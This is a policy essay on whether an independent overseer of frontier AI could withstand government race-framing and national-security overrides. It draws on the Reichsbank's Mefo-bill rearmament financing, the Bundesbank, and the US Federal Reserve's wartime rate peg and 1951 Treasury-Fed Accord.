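# Race pressure and national-security overrides of independent AI oversight

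## What overriding an independent overseer means

An independent overseer is a public or publicly supervised body that can judge, delay or refuse something without taking instructions from the government of the day. Examples include a central bank that sets interest rates, a regulator that licenses nuclear reactors, and a court that approves secret surveillance. Governments set up such bodies partly because they expect to be tempted later into decisions they would regret. War and national security strain this arrangement most, and governments have often responded by removing the bodies' independence. An override is any step by which a government gets a result the overseer refused, or would have refused if asked.

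The same problem now arises for AI. Several groups want a public body with the power to block the release of a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time) that looks too dangerous. This body would have to refuse a government that may see AI as a contest with China that the country must not lose.

### Why central banks are the usual model

Central bank independence means that the officials who set interest rates can do so without a minister's approval. Andrew Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, describes it in *The institutional form of independent central banks* as insulation from short-term political pressure within a democratic framework. According to the political science site Good Authority (2025), most countries have written this independence into law over the past 35 years, usually through long fixed terms for governors, protection against arbitrary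 dismissal and a mandate that puts stable prices first.

The economic argument for central bank independence is that governments have a reason to break their promises of low inflation. Once people have set wages and prices based on such a promise, allowing a little extra inflation would cut unemployment for a while and shrink the real value of the government's debts. People expect this and raise wages and prices in advance, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no lasting gain in jobs. Giving control over inflation policy to a body that does not face this temptation makes the promise believable. Bailey (2026), in *Central bank independence*, calls this a commitment device. The opposite arrangement, in which the central bank has to accommodate government borrowing, is called fiscal dominance.

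The independence is only partial. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target, the Bank of England decides only how to meet it, and Parliament can change the whole framework.

Central bank independence appeals to people who worry about AI because a central bank can refuse a finance minister, who mostly has to accept the decision. Nobody outside the leading AI companies has comparable power over them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators can inspect a model and warn about it but cannot stop its release. The paper does not count this as control, which it says requires people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and prevent the action in time to make a difference.

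Some proposals closely copy the central bank. Aipolis' *A civic framework for the age of AI*, one individual's draft, would create a seven-member commission to certify frontier models before release. Members would serve staggered fourteen-year terms, and a president could remove them only for cause, meaning a stated fault and not a policy disagreement. The commission would fund itself. The campaign group ControlAI wants an independent regulator outside the Commerce Department. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, instead prefers the model of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

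Bailey's account of his own institution suggests that an AI overseer's independence would probably be harder to sustain than that of a central bank setting interest rates. A central bank typically has two jobs, stable prices and a stable financial system, and he thinks independence is harder to sustain in the second. The goal of stable prices can be expressed as a single number, but financial stability has no such measure because success means that nothing happens. Interest rates also act on the economy as a whole, whereas financial rules require particular firms to do things they would rather not do. Those firms lobby, and they lobby harder as the last crisis fades from memory. In Bailey's experience, the challenge to independence is most forceful where the central bank regulates individual firms. An AI overseer would do only this kind of work, regulating a handful of very large companies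 with no agreed measure of acceptable risk.

### Legal and actual independence

Legal independence is the protection the law gives an overseer, such as fixed terms, limits on dismissal and bans on giving it instructions. Actual independence is what the overseer can refuse in practice without the government replacing, bypassing or overruling it. Overseers often have more of one than the other.

Suppose a country has a Dam Safety Board. Its five members serve seven-year terms, ministers may not instruct them, and only a court can remove them. By law, a reservoir may be filled if the board has not ruled within ninety days of an application. The board refuses to let a new reservoir fill, and the energy ministry, which employs the inspectors, moves them all to another project. When the operator applies again, the deadline passes without an inspection report or a ruling, and the reservoir is filled.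 The minister has broken no rule and the members still have all their legal protections, but the board can no longer refuse anything.

An overseer can also be independent without formal protection. The economist Henry Thornton wrote in 1802 that the Bank of England was "quite independent of the executive government", when the bank was lending the government a great deal of money and no formal rule protected it. Thornton attributed the lending to mutual convenience and long habit. Bailey, who recounts this, thinks the bank's independence rested on aligned interests, which gave the government little reason to pressure it. Such independence is real while the interests match, but it offers little protection once a government badly wants something the overseer would refuse.

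Researchers can score an overseer's legal independence fairly easily, but its independence in practice is harder to judge. Addis Fortune describes a Bank of England index of financial regulators' legal independence that covers who appoints the head, for how long, and how hard dismissal is. After the German payments company Wirecard collapsed, the European Securities and Markets Authority saw a heightened risk of finance ministry influence over German supervisors, based on how often and in how much detail they reported to the ministry. That influence would be hard to detect from the statutes. For central banks, GIS Reports' *The myths of central bank independence* questions the labels "dependent" and "independent" themselves. A "dependent" bank that has to buy government bonds can sell them soon afterwards and undo the effect, while an "independent" bank can choose to rescue a government.

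An overseer that no government has ever overridden may be strong, or it may have learned never to refuse anything that matters, so the lack of overrides does not by itself show strength. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a power to stop as a claim rather than a fact if nobody has used or tested it, and the same caution applies to an overseer's strength.

Legal protection still matters, because without it even a respected body depends on goodwill. The OECD advises countries to anchor central bank independence in the constitution or in primary legislation. The AI bodies of the early 2020s had no such protection. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, has no basis in legislation, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) attributes the changes in its scope to political rather than technical decisions. The US government dismantled and repurposed the institute's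 American counterpart after less than two years, according to Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026).

### Five routes of override

A government that wants a different answer from an overseer has five ways to get it.

- Replacing the people: the government dismisses the members who refuse, or waits for their terms to end and appoints successors who will agree.
- Changing the law: the legislature abolishes the body, narrows its powers or rewrites its goal.
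- Going round the body: the government reaches the same result through another agency, a private firm or a legal channel where the overseer has no say.
- Using an exemption: the government invokes a clause, often one for defence or emergencies, that takes the case out of the overseer's hands. The most open version is an override clause, which lets a government overrule the body under stated conditions such as publication or a time limit.
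- Withholding information, money or a quorum: the body keeps its powers on paper but lacks the facts, the staff or the minimum number of members it needs to reach a decision.

Most legal protections block only one way of overriding an overseer. A for-cause removal rule makes it harder to replace the members but doesn't stop the president from leaving a seat empty. Entrenching a protection in a constitution or treaty prevents an ordinary law from removing it. A body with its own revenue is protected from budget cuts, though it may still depend on an intelligence agency for facts. Laws can't easily prevent officials from bypassing the body, since the drafters would have to foresee every other channel.

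The routes also differ in how much attention they attract. Donald Trump's threats to fire the chair of the US Federal Reserve and his attempt to remove one of its governors drew worldwide comment, including McGeever's *Risky central bank politicisation* (2025). A hiring freeze at a testing office would draw much less but can be just as effective.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from the AI company OpenAI, would require the most capable models to be evaluated before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that the requirement would be only as binding as CAISI's capacity allowed. Whoever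 sets CAISI's staffing level would therefore decide how effective the check is, much as the energy ministry did with the imaginary dam.

### Race framing

Race framing is the claim that falling behind a rival state in AI is so dangerous that oversight which slows development harms national security. President Trump used this framing in Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He declared the country to be "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and concluded that, to win, American AI companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The order's immediate target was AI laws passed by individual US states. His position had changed little by September 2026, when reporters asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation and he replied that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville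 and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

Companies have made the argument too. Christopher Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, told the White House science office that state AI laws could "hinder our economic competitiveness and undermine our national security". He argued that states can enforce such laws far more easily against American firms than against Chinese ones, so each new rule gives China an advantage. He proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. By its 2026 proposal, OpenAI had come to support mandatory evaluation, though still without a power to block.

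In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) calls the policy that follows from race framing the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its premise is that an extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. Abiri argues that this premise assumes that a lead won through speed will last, that regulation slows developers down, and that the country ends up safer on balance even after counting the risks it took on. He rejects all three assumptions, but a government can act on them even if they are wrong.

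Race framing is the claim that oversight itself would make a country lose the AI race. Someone can believe there is a race without making that claim. Anthropic, for example, argued in 2026 that the United States and its allies should try to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by tightening export controls and stopping Chinese developers from training their models on the output of American ones. Neither measure requires a weaker overseer at home.

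A regulator that delays a product normally weighs safety against profit or convenience, and safety is a respectable reason for delay. When AI development is framed as a race between countries, the delay itself is seen as a danger to the country, and the regulator has to justify it against opposition from the ministry of defence. Abiri observes that this framing turns policy choices with several legitimate answers into questions of national survival, in which leniency is the only patriotic option.

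### Why a government might be right to override

None of this makes an override wrong. Voters choose the government and can remove it, but they cannot remove a commissioner with a fourteen-year term. Bailey accepts that critics are entitled to ask why an unelected institution should hold so much power. Paul Tucker (2020), in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, complains that defenders of central banks answer almost entirely in economic terms, which he thinks falls well short of justifying such bodies in a constitutional democracy. Roufos (2025), writing from the left in *Are we all Lisa Cook?*, doubts whether central bank independence is worth defending and rejects the idea that the only alternative is authoritarian meddling.

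The point is stronger for defence, because if a country loses a war or a rival breaks into its power grid, the government answers for it and the safety regulator generally does not. The government also sees classified intelligence that an overseer may never receive. It might know that a rival is about to deploy a capability, and that a delayed model would be the best protection against it. An overseer whose job is to judge whether one model is safe has no mandate to weigh that, so it could apply its rules correctly and still leave the country worse off.

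Overseers also make mistakes, and one that nobody can overrule can persist in an error for a long time. The Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* finds the record of discretionary monetary policy "not encouraging" and favors accountability and transparency over independence. A Cato Institute commentary complains that recent financial crises left the impression that central banks had faced no consequences for their collective failure and had become more powerful.

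The democratic argument has a weakness, however. Elected legislators wrote the overseer's law, usually knowing that some later government would want to escape it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move past a level fixed in advance, so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic. A minister who sets aside a rule of that kind may be correcting a mistake or giving in to the temptation the rule was meant to guard against, and the two are hard to tell apart during a crisis.

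How a government overrides an overseer therefore matters as much as whether it does. When a legislature changes the law in public and gives its reasons, voters can judge the choice and reverse it. If the government quietly leaves the overseer short of staff, voters have no public decision to judge. The appeal to democracy supports open legislation far better than quiet understaffing, even when both produce the same result.

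Governments have had to decide whether to override independent overseers when financing wars, building reactors and spying on suspects. Some did so with almost no consequences, some faced serious consequences, and a few found that they could not do it. The reasons for these different outcomes are the best available evidence on whether an AI overseer could keep refusing a government that believes it is in a race.

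## The Reichsbank, rearmament and the Bundesbank

The Reichsbank, Germany's central bank from 1876 to 1945, had unusually strong legal independence in the mid-1920s, but a decade later it was financing Hitler's rearmament. Its West German successor, the Bundesbank, kept its independence for four decades under an ordinary law that any parliamentary majority could have repealed. The wording of the two banks' laws only partly explains these different outcomes.

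### Legal independence, 1922 to 1939

Before 1922 the chancellor headed the Reichsbank and could give it orders, but the historian Simon Mee's *In Search of the Reichsbank* finds only two such orders before the First World War. In one, in 1887, Bismarck told the bank to stop accepting Russian securities as collateral, for reasons of foreign policy. A reserve rule limited the bank more than the chancellor did, by requiring it to hold gold or other legal tender worth a third of its banknotes. In 1914 the government got around this rule by letting the Reichsbank count notes from new subsidiaries, called loan bureaus, in place of gold. The bureaus issued these notes against collateral that included the government's own war bonds. The money supply grew fivefold during the war.

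The Allies demanded that Germany make its central bank independent as a condition for postponing reparations, the payments Germany owed after its defeat. The Autonomy Law of May 1922 freed the bank's directors from government instructions and left ministers no way to remove them. Within weeks, the Allied Reparation Commission complained that the government still had a say in appointments and that the law set no limit on what the bank could lend the state.

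The bank could now refuse the government credit, but it kept lending, and by November 1923 a one-kilogram loaf of bread cost 428 billion marks. Rudolf Havenstein, the bank's president, believed that reparations were causing the inflation and that cutting off the government would be a catastrophe. He saw himself first of all as a civil servant of the Reich. In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, and the government used the bank's money to pay the wages of workers who went on strike against them. The economic historian Albrecht Ritschl, writing in Brechtken and Loose's *From the Reichsbank to the Bundesbank* (2024), a study that the Bundesbank paid for, thinks the directors had no realistic way to refuse, because refusing would have created a myth that the bank had stabbed the country in the back. After the government gave up the Ruhr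 campaign in September, the directors announced that they would stop buying Treasury bills in November, and they did. They had held the legal power to refuse for more than a year, but used it only when the national emergency was over.

The same law also protected Havenstein when the government had good reason to replace him. Ministers wanted a new president to give people confidence in a new currency, but Havenstein cited the Autonomy Law and stayed until he died that November. Mee concludes that the law prolonged the crisis.

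The Bank Act of 1924 closed both gaps the Reparation Commission had found. It capped the bank's lending to the government at a small amount, and it had a general council of seven Germans and seven foreigners choose the directors. One of the foreigners, the commissioner for the note issue, could stop the printing of banknotes. These protections ended at different times.

| Protection | Introduced | How it ended |
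|---|---|---|
| Freedom from government instructions | 1922 | A law of February 1937 placed the bank under Hitler |
| Foreign commissioner who could stop the printing of banknotes | 1924 | The Young Plan, a new reparations agreement, abolished the post in 1930 |
| Foreign half of the general council | 1924 | Germans replaced the foreign members in 1930 under the same plan |
| General council that appointed the directors | 1924 | The government abolished it in October 1933 and gave the appointments to the head of state |
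| Cap on lending to the government | 1924 | The bank itself helped to get round it from 1934, and from 1939 Hitler set the amount |

The foreign officials, whom Berlin could not dismiss, had therefore gone three years before Hitler took power. The bank's independence had also lost support in Germany. Hjalmar Schacht, who succeeded Havenstein, used it to fight elected governments in public. In 1929 he agreed to help with a loan only if a budget law was passed, which led the finance minister to resign. The Social Democrats had long favored an autonomous central bank but now accused Schacht of running an additional government. Schacht's successor, Hans Luther, twice refused to finance job creation programs during the Depression.

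### How a Mefo bill worked

Schacht resigned in 1930, aligned himself with the Nazis and became Reichsbank president again in March 1933. When Hitler asked what the bank could contribute to job creation and rearmament, he answered, according to Mee, "Any amount, my Führer". The historian Simone Reinhardt, whose work Mee draws on, thinks Schacht regarded independence as necessary in a democracy, where politicians clamored for money, but less necessary in a dictatorship he expected to steer.

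The lending cap was still in force. However, it did not stop the bank from buying commercial bills, which are written promises by one firm to pay another on a fixed date, usually for goods. A bank that buys such a bill before the date, for slightly less than its face value, is said to discount it. In 1932 officials had already paid for public works with government debt in the form of commercial bills, an arrangement that Ritschl places "right at the edge of legality". Schacht used the same idea on a far larger scale for weapons. Prosecutors at Nuremberg, where the Allies tried the leading Nazis after the war, described the method in a transcript that the French history site PHDN (1945) hosts. With details from Mee and Ritschl added, it worked like this:

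1. An arms manufacturer delivers, say, one million Reichsmarks' worth of shells to the army.
2. Instead of taking cash, the manufacturer draws a bill for one million on a company called the Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft (Society for Metallurgical Research), or Mefo.
3. Mefo accepts the bill, which makes it the debtor on paper. It is a shell company with a capital of only one million Reichsmarks, and officials on loan from the Reichsbank sign on its behalf. The state guarantees the debt.
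4. The manufacturer keeps the bill to earn interest or sells it to an ordinary bank. Whoever holds it can take it to the Reichsbank at any time and receive cash.
5. The bill formally falls due within three months, but the parties can keep renewing it for up to five years. Until then the government has its shells and has paid nothing.

On paper the Reichsbank was buying a private company's debt, so the cap on lending to the government did not apply. The debt appeared neither in the bank's published statements nor in the budget, which hid the scale of rearmament from other countries. The bank's lawyers approved the scheme. Wilhelm Vocke, one of the directors, defended its legality at Nuremberg, in testimony that Harvard's Nuremberg Trials Project has put online. He said the Depression had left hardly any other bills to buy, but conceded that Mefo bills fell short of what a central bank should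 normally hold.

The government stopped issuing Mefo bills in the spring of 1938, when the total had reached 12 billion Reichsmarks. Estimates of their share of arms spending vary. Schacht put it at about a third, according to the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT* (1946). German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of sources, says the bills paid for about 50 percent of weapons purchases from 1934 to 1936. The historian Roger Moorhouse, in *How was Germany able to afford the astronomical cost of rearmament*, also says around half, but he counts only 10 billion Reichsmarks of bills in a program that he says cost more than 60 billion, which is less than a sixth.

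Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of years. Schacht said the Reichsbank contributed 3.25 billion Reichsmarks in each of the last three budget years. That was 46 percent of the 7 billion spent on arms in 1936–37 and 36 percent of the 9 billion spent in 1937–38. The bills mattered most at the beginning, when secrecy was most valuable and other money was hardest to find. Schacht was also on trial for helping to prepare the war, so he had reason to prefer a low figure.

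### The directors object

Schacht told the court that he had built a brake into the scheme, because the bills would fall due after five years and the government would then have to cut arms spending to repay them. The brake depended on the government choosing to repay. Once the economy reached full employment in 1936, rearmament began to push up prices, and Schacht threatened to resign unless the government stopped issuing the bills and started redeeming them. It redeemed a small amount. He later said he had ended the credits in 1938 to slow rearmament, but the prosecutors said the government had dropped the bills because it no longer needed to hide its arms program.

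Whatever the reason, rearmament continued without them. By Schacht's figures, arms spending rose to 11 billion Reichsmarks in the next budget year and 20.5 billion the year after. The government borrowed from the public until people would not lend any more. A loan of 1.5 billion Reichsmarks that closed in January 1939 fell 415 million short. At the start of that month, Hitler turned back to the Reichsbank for credit.

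On 7 January 1939 the Reichsbank's entire board of directors signed a memorandum warning Hitler that the currency was in danger. It survives in the Nuremberg files as *Telegram and letter to Hitler* (Schacht, 1939). The value of banknotes in circulation had risen from 5.3 to 8.2 billion Reichsmarks in the previous ten months, a larger increase than in the five years before, even excluding the notes needed for newly annexed Austria and the Sudetenland. The bank had run out of gold and foreign exchange. About 3 billion Reichsmarks of Mefo bills would fall due in 1939, and the government could not pay them. The directors asked Hitler to limit spending to what taxes and ordinary loans could cover, and to leave the use of the money market to the bank.

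The Reichsbank's directors did not object to rearmament itself. They wrote that the bank had accepted much of the responsibility for financing it, knowing the danger to the currency, and that they had "gladly cooperated to attain the great goal". At Nuremberg, Vocke said that a central bank could not make political or military demands because these were outside its remit. His explanation is convenient but partly persuasive. A body with a narrow mandate can object only on grounds within that mandate, and by 1939 a threat to the currency was not going to stop Hitler.

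Hitler dismissed Schacht and two other directors on 20 January, citing a paragraph of the Bank Act. In his *Letter to Schacht, thanking him for his service* (Hitler, 1939), he said Schacht's name would always be linked with the first phase of rearmament. He kept Schacht in the cabinet as a minister without a department. Vocke and another director, Karl Blessing, had to press for their own release, which came in February. The new president, Walther Funk, was already minister of economics. According to the United Press Association's *Schacht Dismissed*, a news report from that week, Hitler ordered Funk to make the bank "unconditionally subject to the State's sovereignty".

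The law that did this gave Hitler the power to instruct, appoint and dismiss the directors, and let the bank's president decide policy alone instead of by majority vote. The government adopted it in secret within weeks of the memorandum and published it only in June. Mee attributes the secrecy to concern about public opinion. The regime had already banned every other party, but it still thought Germans might object to losing an independent central bank, although the bank had lost most of its independence years earlier.

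The Reichsbank served the regime even though its directors protested over the currency. In the Bundesbank's *Study on central banking history in Germany between 1924 and 1970 unveiled*, Ritschl calls it a "willing stooge and receiver of stolen goods". Brechtken and Loose's contributors show that the bank helped to dismiss its Jewish staff in March 1933 and then to record and seize the assets of Jews who fled the country. At first, emigrants who had paid an exit tax could take out half of their remaining assets in foreign currency, but by 1938 they could take almost nothing. Blessing, who signed the 1939 memorandum, had taken part two months earlier in the conference that imposed a fine of one billion Reichsmarks on Germany's Jews after the pogrom of November 1938. During the war the bank helped to strip the occupied countries of their wealth. It also stored gold from the extermination camps,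 including gold from victims' teeth, and sold it as bars with forged stamps.

### The Bundesbank Act

In 1948 the Allies set up a new central bank for the western zones, the Bank deutscher Länder (Bank of the German States). The Americans modelled it partly on the Federal Reserve, with a separate central bank in each state. German politicians could not instruct it, though an Allied commission could until 1951. Vocke became its dominant figure.

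In May 1956 the bank raised its main lending rate by a full percentage point, to 5.5 percent, to cool a boom. Konrad Adenauer, the chancellor, attacked the decision in a speech to industrialists in Cologne. He compared it to a guillotine that would fall on ordinary people, and complained that the bank answered to neither parliament nor government. But two of his own ministers had supported the increase, most of the press sided with the bank, and the bank did not back down.

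Parliament passed the Bundesbank Act the following year, with Adenauer still in office. The Act made the new bank independent of government instructions when it used its powers, and capped its lending to the federal government. It also required the bank to support the government's general economic policy as far as its own task allowed, and let ministers postpone a decision by up to two weeks. The constitution required only that a federal central bank exist. The bank's legal protection was in some respects weaker than under the Act of 1924, which did not require the bank to support the government's policy and rested on an agreement with foreign powers.

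### Why an ordinary law held

The Bundesbank had an easier job than the Reichsbank because it did not face fiscal dominance and no government asked it to pay for a war. The currency reform of 1948 had wiped out most of the government's domestic debt, and a settlement in London soon afterwards cut what Germany owed abroad. Ritschl argues that, as a result, government budgets posed no serious threat to stable money for another two decades.

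The Bundesbank's powers were also narrow. The states wanted to keep their influence over local banks, so the compromise behind the 1957 Act did not make the Bundesbank responsible for supervising banks and gave it almost nothing to do except keep money stable. It therefore avoided most of the work that Bailey considers hardest to combine with independence, telling individual firms what to do. The states also had influence over the Bundesbank itself, because the heads of the state central banks sat on the council that set interest rates, and a chancellor could not choose them alone.

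Adenauer's failure in 1956 also depended on public support for the bank. As chancellor, he could have asked parliament for more control over it, but he would have had to openly oppose a popular institution and much of the press. Public support protects an overseer by making an override politically damaging to those who order it. This protection doesn't have to be written into law, but it requires elections and a free press, and Germany had neither in 1939.

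The usual explanation for this support is that Germans had learned from experience. Hyperinflation destroyed their savings in 1923, and price controls and a black market had made their money nearly useless again by 1948, so they trusted a bank that politicians could not control. There is good evidence that Germans did fear inflation. Luther recalled that the worry was widespread even during the Depression, when prices were falling.

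Mee objects that this history did not obviously favor independence. The Reichsbank had been free of government instructions during the worst months of hyperinflation and during the deflation of the early 1930s, which helped raise unemployment and push voters toward the political extremes. Opponents of an independent central bank used these facts in the debates before 1957. In his view, central bankers had to shape the memory of the Reichsbank before it could support their case. He calls the result "monetary mythology" and traces it to Schacht's trial.

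At Nuremberg the prosecutors treated the memorandum of January 1939 as evidence against Schacht, since the directors had objected only on financial grounds and seemed to want to escape responsibility. Schacht's lawyer presented it as a brave refusal, and linked the Reichsbank's loss of independence to Schacht's dismissal, as if the bank had been independent until then. Vocke testified for the defence that Hitler had called the memorandum mutiny, but he had heard this second-hand and was unsure who had told him. According to the text of the judgment on PHDN, the judges found that Schacht had devised the Mefo system, yet they acquitted him, partly because of the memorandum. A German court then classed him as a major offender and sentenced him to eight years of hard labour, but he won his release on appeal in 1948.

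Two of the men who had signed the memorandum, Vocke and Blessing, later ran West Germany's central bank. Vocke led the Bank deutscher Länder until 1957, and Blessing led the Bundesbank until the end of 1969. Their press chief for much of that time was a defence lawyer whom Vocke had met at Nuremberg. Both presidents cited the memorandum as proof that independent central bankers had stood up to Hitler. Blessing relied on it again in the 1960s, when newspapers reported that he had belonged to a circle of industrialists and officials around Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS.

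Ritschl's account supports much of this. He describes "regulatory myth" around the Bundesbank's founding, and says that central bankers in the 1950s invoked the trauma of inflation to resist politicians who wanted looser money. The two explanations are compatible, since inflation gave Germans a reason to care about stable money and the central bankers persuaded them that an independent bank was the way to get it. Mee's case is stronger on where the myth came from than on how much it protected the bank, because it is hard to measure how many voters the story persuaded. If Mee is even partly right, the Bundesbank's leaders worked to win support for it by telling a version of the past that left out most of what the Reichsbank had done.

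The European Central Bank inherited the Bundesbank's design, but European governments protected its independence by treaty instead of relying on public support. The Bundesbank had given way at least once when security was at stake. In 1967, while the United States was pressing West Germany to help pay for American troops stationed there, Blessing promised the Federal Reserve in writing that the Bundesbank would not exchange its dollars for American gold. No law required him to. After he retired, he said he had been under political pressure and blamed himself for being weak.

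## The Federal Reserve's wartime peg and the model of fiscal dominance

Unlike the Bundesbank, the US Federal Reserve had to help finance a war. It held down interest rates on government debt during the Second World War and kept doing so for more than five years after the war ended. In 1951, during the Korean War, it refused to continue, despite the president's open opposition.

### Fixed interest rates, 1942 to 1950

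Between the end of 1941 and the end of 1945, US Treasury debt rose from $58 billion to $276 billion, according to Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. To keep this borrowing cheap, the Treasury and the Fed fixed a rate for each type of debt. By mid-1942 the pattern looked like this:

| Type of debt | Pegged interest rate |
|---|---|
| Three-month Treasury bills | ⅜ percent |
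| One-year debt | ⅞ percent |
| 10-year bonds | 2 percent |
| 16-year bonds | 2¼ percent |
| Longest bonds | 2½ percent |

A central bank pegs the interest rate on a bond by standing ready to buy it at a fixed price. A $100 bond that pays $2.50 a year yields 2.5 percent if bought for $100, and more if bought for less. Whenever sellers threatened to push the price below $100, the Fed bought at $100. It paid with newly created money, which it added to the reserves that commercial banks keep with it. The Fed therefore had to buy whatever private investors would not hold, and could no longer decide how much money to create. Its holdings of Treasury debt rose from $2.8 billion in September 1939 to $19.4 billion in December 1945, according to Hall and Sargent's *Financing Big US Federal Expenditures Surges*.

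The peg also changed which debt investors wanted to hold. A long-term bond normally pays more than a short-term bill because its price may fall before it is due, but the Fed had removed that risk. Investors could hold a bond that was as safe as a bill and paid more than six times the interest. The Chicago Fed finds that from 1943 they preferred the longer debt, and by 1947 the Fed owned almost all the short-term debt.

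The Fed agreed to the peg to help finance the war, as it had helped finance the First World War. Officials also wanted to avoid repeating the mistake made after 1918, when interest rates rose and the Liberty Bonds that the public had bought to support the war lost value. *Debt and Taxes in Eight U.S. Wars and Two Insurrections* (Hall and Sargent 2020) argues that these losses turned many new investors against government debt, and that the Treasury fixed rates in the next war in response.

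Price controls held back inflation until 1946. Once the government lifted them, prices rose by 17.6 percent in twelve months and by 9.5 percent in the next twelve. Inflation this high would seem to call for higher interest rates, and the Fed and the Treasury did agree to raise short-term rates in steps in 1947 and 1948, but nobody questioned the 2½ percent ceiling on long-term bond yields.

Part of the explanation, according to Hetzel and Leach in *The Fiftieth Anniversary of the Treasury-Fed Accord*, is that the Fed's leaders did not think they could stop inflation. (Leach had worked at the Fed during the dispute.) The leaders blamed rising prices on speculation or wartime deficits, and many people expected the Depression to return. In May 1947 the directors of the Philadelphia Fed, one of the system's twelve regional banks, urged the Board of Governors in Washington to restrain credit.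 The Board scolded them, writing that no informed person except "monetary cranks" believed in a simple monetary cure for inflation.

The same letter warned that higher rates would greatly increase the government's interest bill. The Treasury secretary would then complain to the president, the president would go to Congress, and the Fed's freedom of action "would in all probability be promptly terminated". The Board also worried about commercial banks, which had bought large amounts of long-term bonds during the war. *Fiscal Dominance and US Monetary Policy*, a Cleveland Fed paper, points out that a sharp rise in rates would have caused them heavy losses.

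In the published version of *The Treasury-Fed Accord* (2001), Hetzel and Leach write that the Treasury "compelled" the Fed to continue the peg. The 1947 letter suggests that the Fed's reason was less clear, since the Board thought that raising rates would do little good and also that Congress would punish it for trying. Either belief alone would have kept rates where they were, so we cannot tell from the rates which one mattered. Which one mattered became easier to see in 1950, when the Fed's leaders changed their minds about inflation.

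### The Korean War and the Accord

President Harry Truman opposed higher interest rates partly because he thought the government owed it to patriotic citizens to protect the value of their war bonds. He had bought Liberty Bonds himself and watched them lose value. His Treasury secretary, John Snyder, agreed. Snyder usually listened to the Fed's advice and then announced the terms of the next bond sale, leaving the Fed to buy whatever did not sell.

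The Korean War began in June 1950. That August the Federal Open Market Committee, which decides what government debt the Fed buys and sells, voted to raise the one-year rate from 1¼ to 1⅜ percent. Allan Sproul, the president of the New York Fed, said, "We have marched up the hill several times and then marched down again." He wanted to tell the Treasury what the Fed would do instead of asking for instructions.

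When Snyder heard, he immediately announced a large sale of 13-month notes at the old rate of 1¼ percent. He expected the Fed to hold rates down, since otherwise the sale would fail. The Fed bought the new notes at the Treasury's price, so the sale succeeded. But at the same time it sold its other short-term debt at lower prices, which raised market rates. The Fed was still unwilling to touch the 2½ percent ceiling on long-term bonds, and in October it promised Snyder that its actions would not affect that rate.

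Chinese troops entered the Korean War in force in late November 1950. Americans remembered the shortages of World War II and rushed to buy goods, and from December to February consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 21 percent. Truman wanted a public promise that the peg would last as long as the fighting. In December he wrote to Thomas McCabe, the Fed's chairman, that a collapse in government bonds would be "exactly what Mr. Stalin wants", the same kind of argument that AI race framing relies on.

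In January 1951, Snyder said in a speech that McCabe had agreed to keep new long-term debt within the 2½ percent rate. McCabe told his colleagues that he had not agreed to this. On 31 January, Truman called the whole committee to the White House, which no president had done before. He told its members that "the present emergency is the greatest this country has ever faced". McCabe replied that the Fed had to promote economic stability and keep the interests of the whole economy in mind, and he proposed further talks with Snyder.

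The two sides gave incompatible accounts of the meeting. The next morning the White House announced that the Fed had "pledged its support to President Truman to maintain the stability of Government securities" for as long as the emergency lasted. According to the committee's memorandum, written right after the meeting, the members had made no commitment. Truman then released a letter to McCabe in which he treated the promise as a fact. Marriner Eccles, a governor and former chairman, gave the memorandum to the newspapers without asking his colleagues, and it made headlines that Sunday.

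Most of the surviving detail comes from the Fed's side, in its minutes, Eccles's memoirs and Leach's recollections. One governor, James Vardaman, contradicted the others. He was an old friend of Truman's and believed that in such an emergency the governors had to follow the president as commander-in-chief. He wrote that McCabe had given Truman "every reason to believe" that the Fed would support the government's financing. Hetzel and Leach find it inconceivable that McCabe promised something only the full committee could grant. But McCabe's reply at the White House was vague enough that Truman may have taken it in good faith as agreement.

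Eccles could do this because he was still a Fed governor. Truman had declined to reappoint him as chairman in 1948, without giving a reason, but his separate term as a governor ran until 1958. Eccles had been about to resign but decided to stay and fight. His fixed term allowed him, as an opponent of the peg, to keep a vote and access to the Fed's records.

The Fed had few other allies. Three senators asked McCabe to withdraw a letter in which the committee had told Truman that the peg was causing inflation. Large banks declined to support the Fed in public. The committee still told the Treasury that from 19 February it would no longer maintain the existing arrangement. The Treasury had to refinance a great deal of debt and expected to borrow more, and the quarrel was unsettling the investors it had to sell to. Snyder was in hospital for a cataract operation, so his assistant secretary, William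 McChesney Martin, negotiated a settlement.

The result was the Treasury-Fed Accord, announced on 4 March 1951. Its single published sentence committed both institutions to financing the government successfully and to minimizing "monetization of the public debt", which means paying for that debt with new money. The unpublished terms were more specific:

- The Fed would leave the rate at which it lent to banks at 1¾ percent until the end of the year.
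- The Treasury would offer holders of 2½ percent bonds a new 2¾ percent bond that they could not sell, but could exchange for a five-year note.
- The Fed would support the price of those notes during the exchange, but would spend no more than $200 million.

The Fed used up the sum in three days. The Treasury asked for more and the Fed refused. Long-term bonds, which had sold for about $100.75 per $100 of face value before the Accord, fell to around $97 later in the year. Investors who sold took a small loss, but the collapse that officials had feared since the war did not happen.

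Truman could still replace the Fed's leadership. Immediately after the announcement, he asked McCabe to resign and appointed Martin, the Treasury's own negotiator, in his place. Martin defended the Fed's independence, though many on Wall Street and among the Fed's staff had expected his appointment to undo what the Fed had won. Years later, Truman met Martin by chance in New York, said only "traitor", and walked on.

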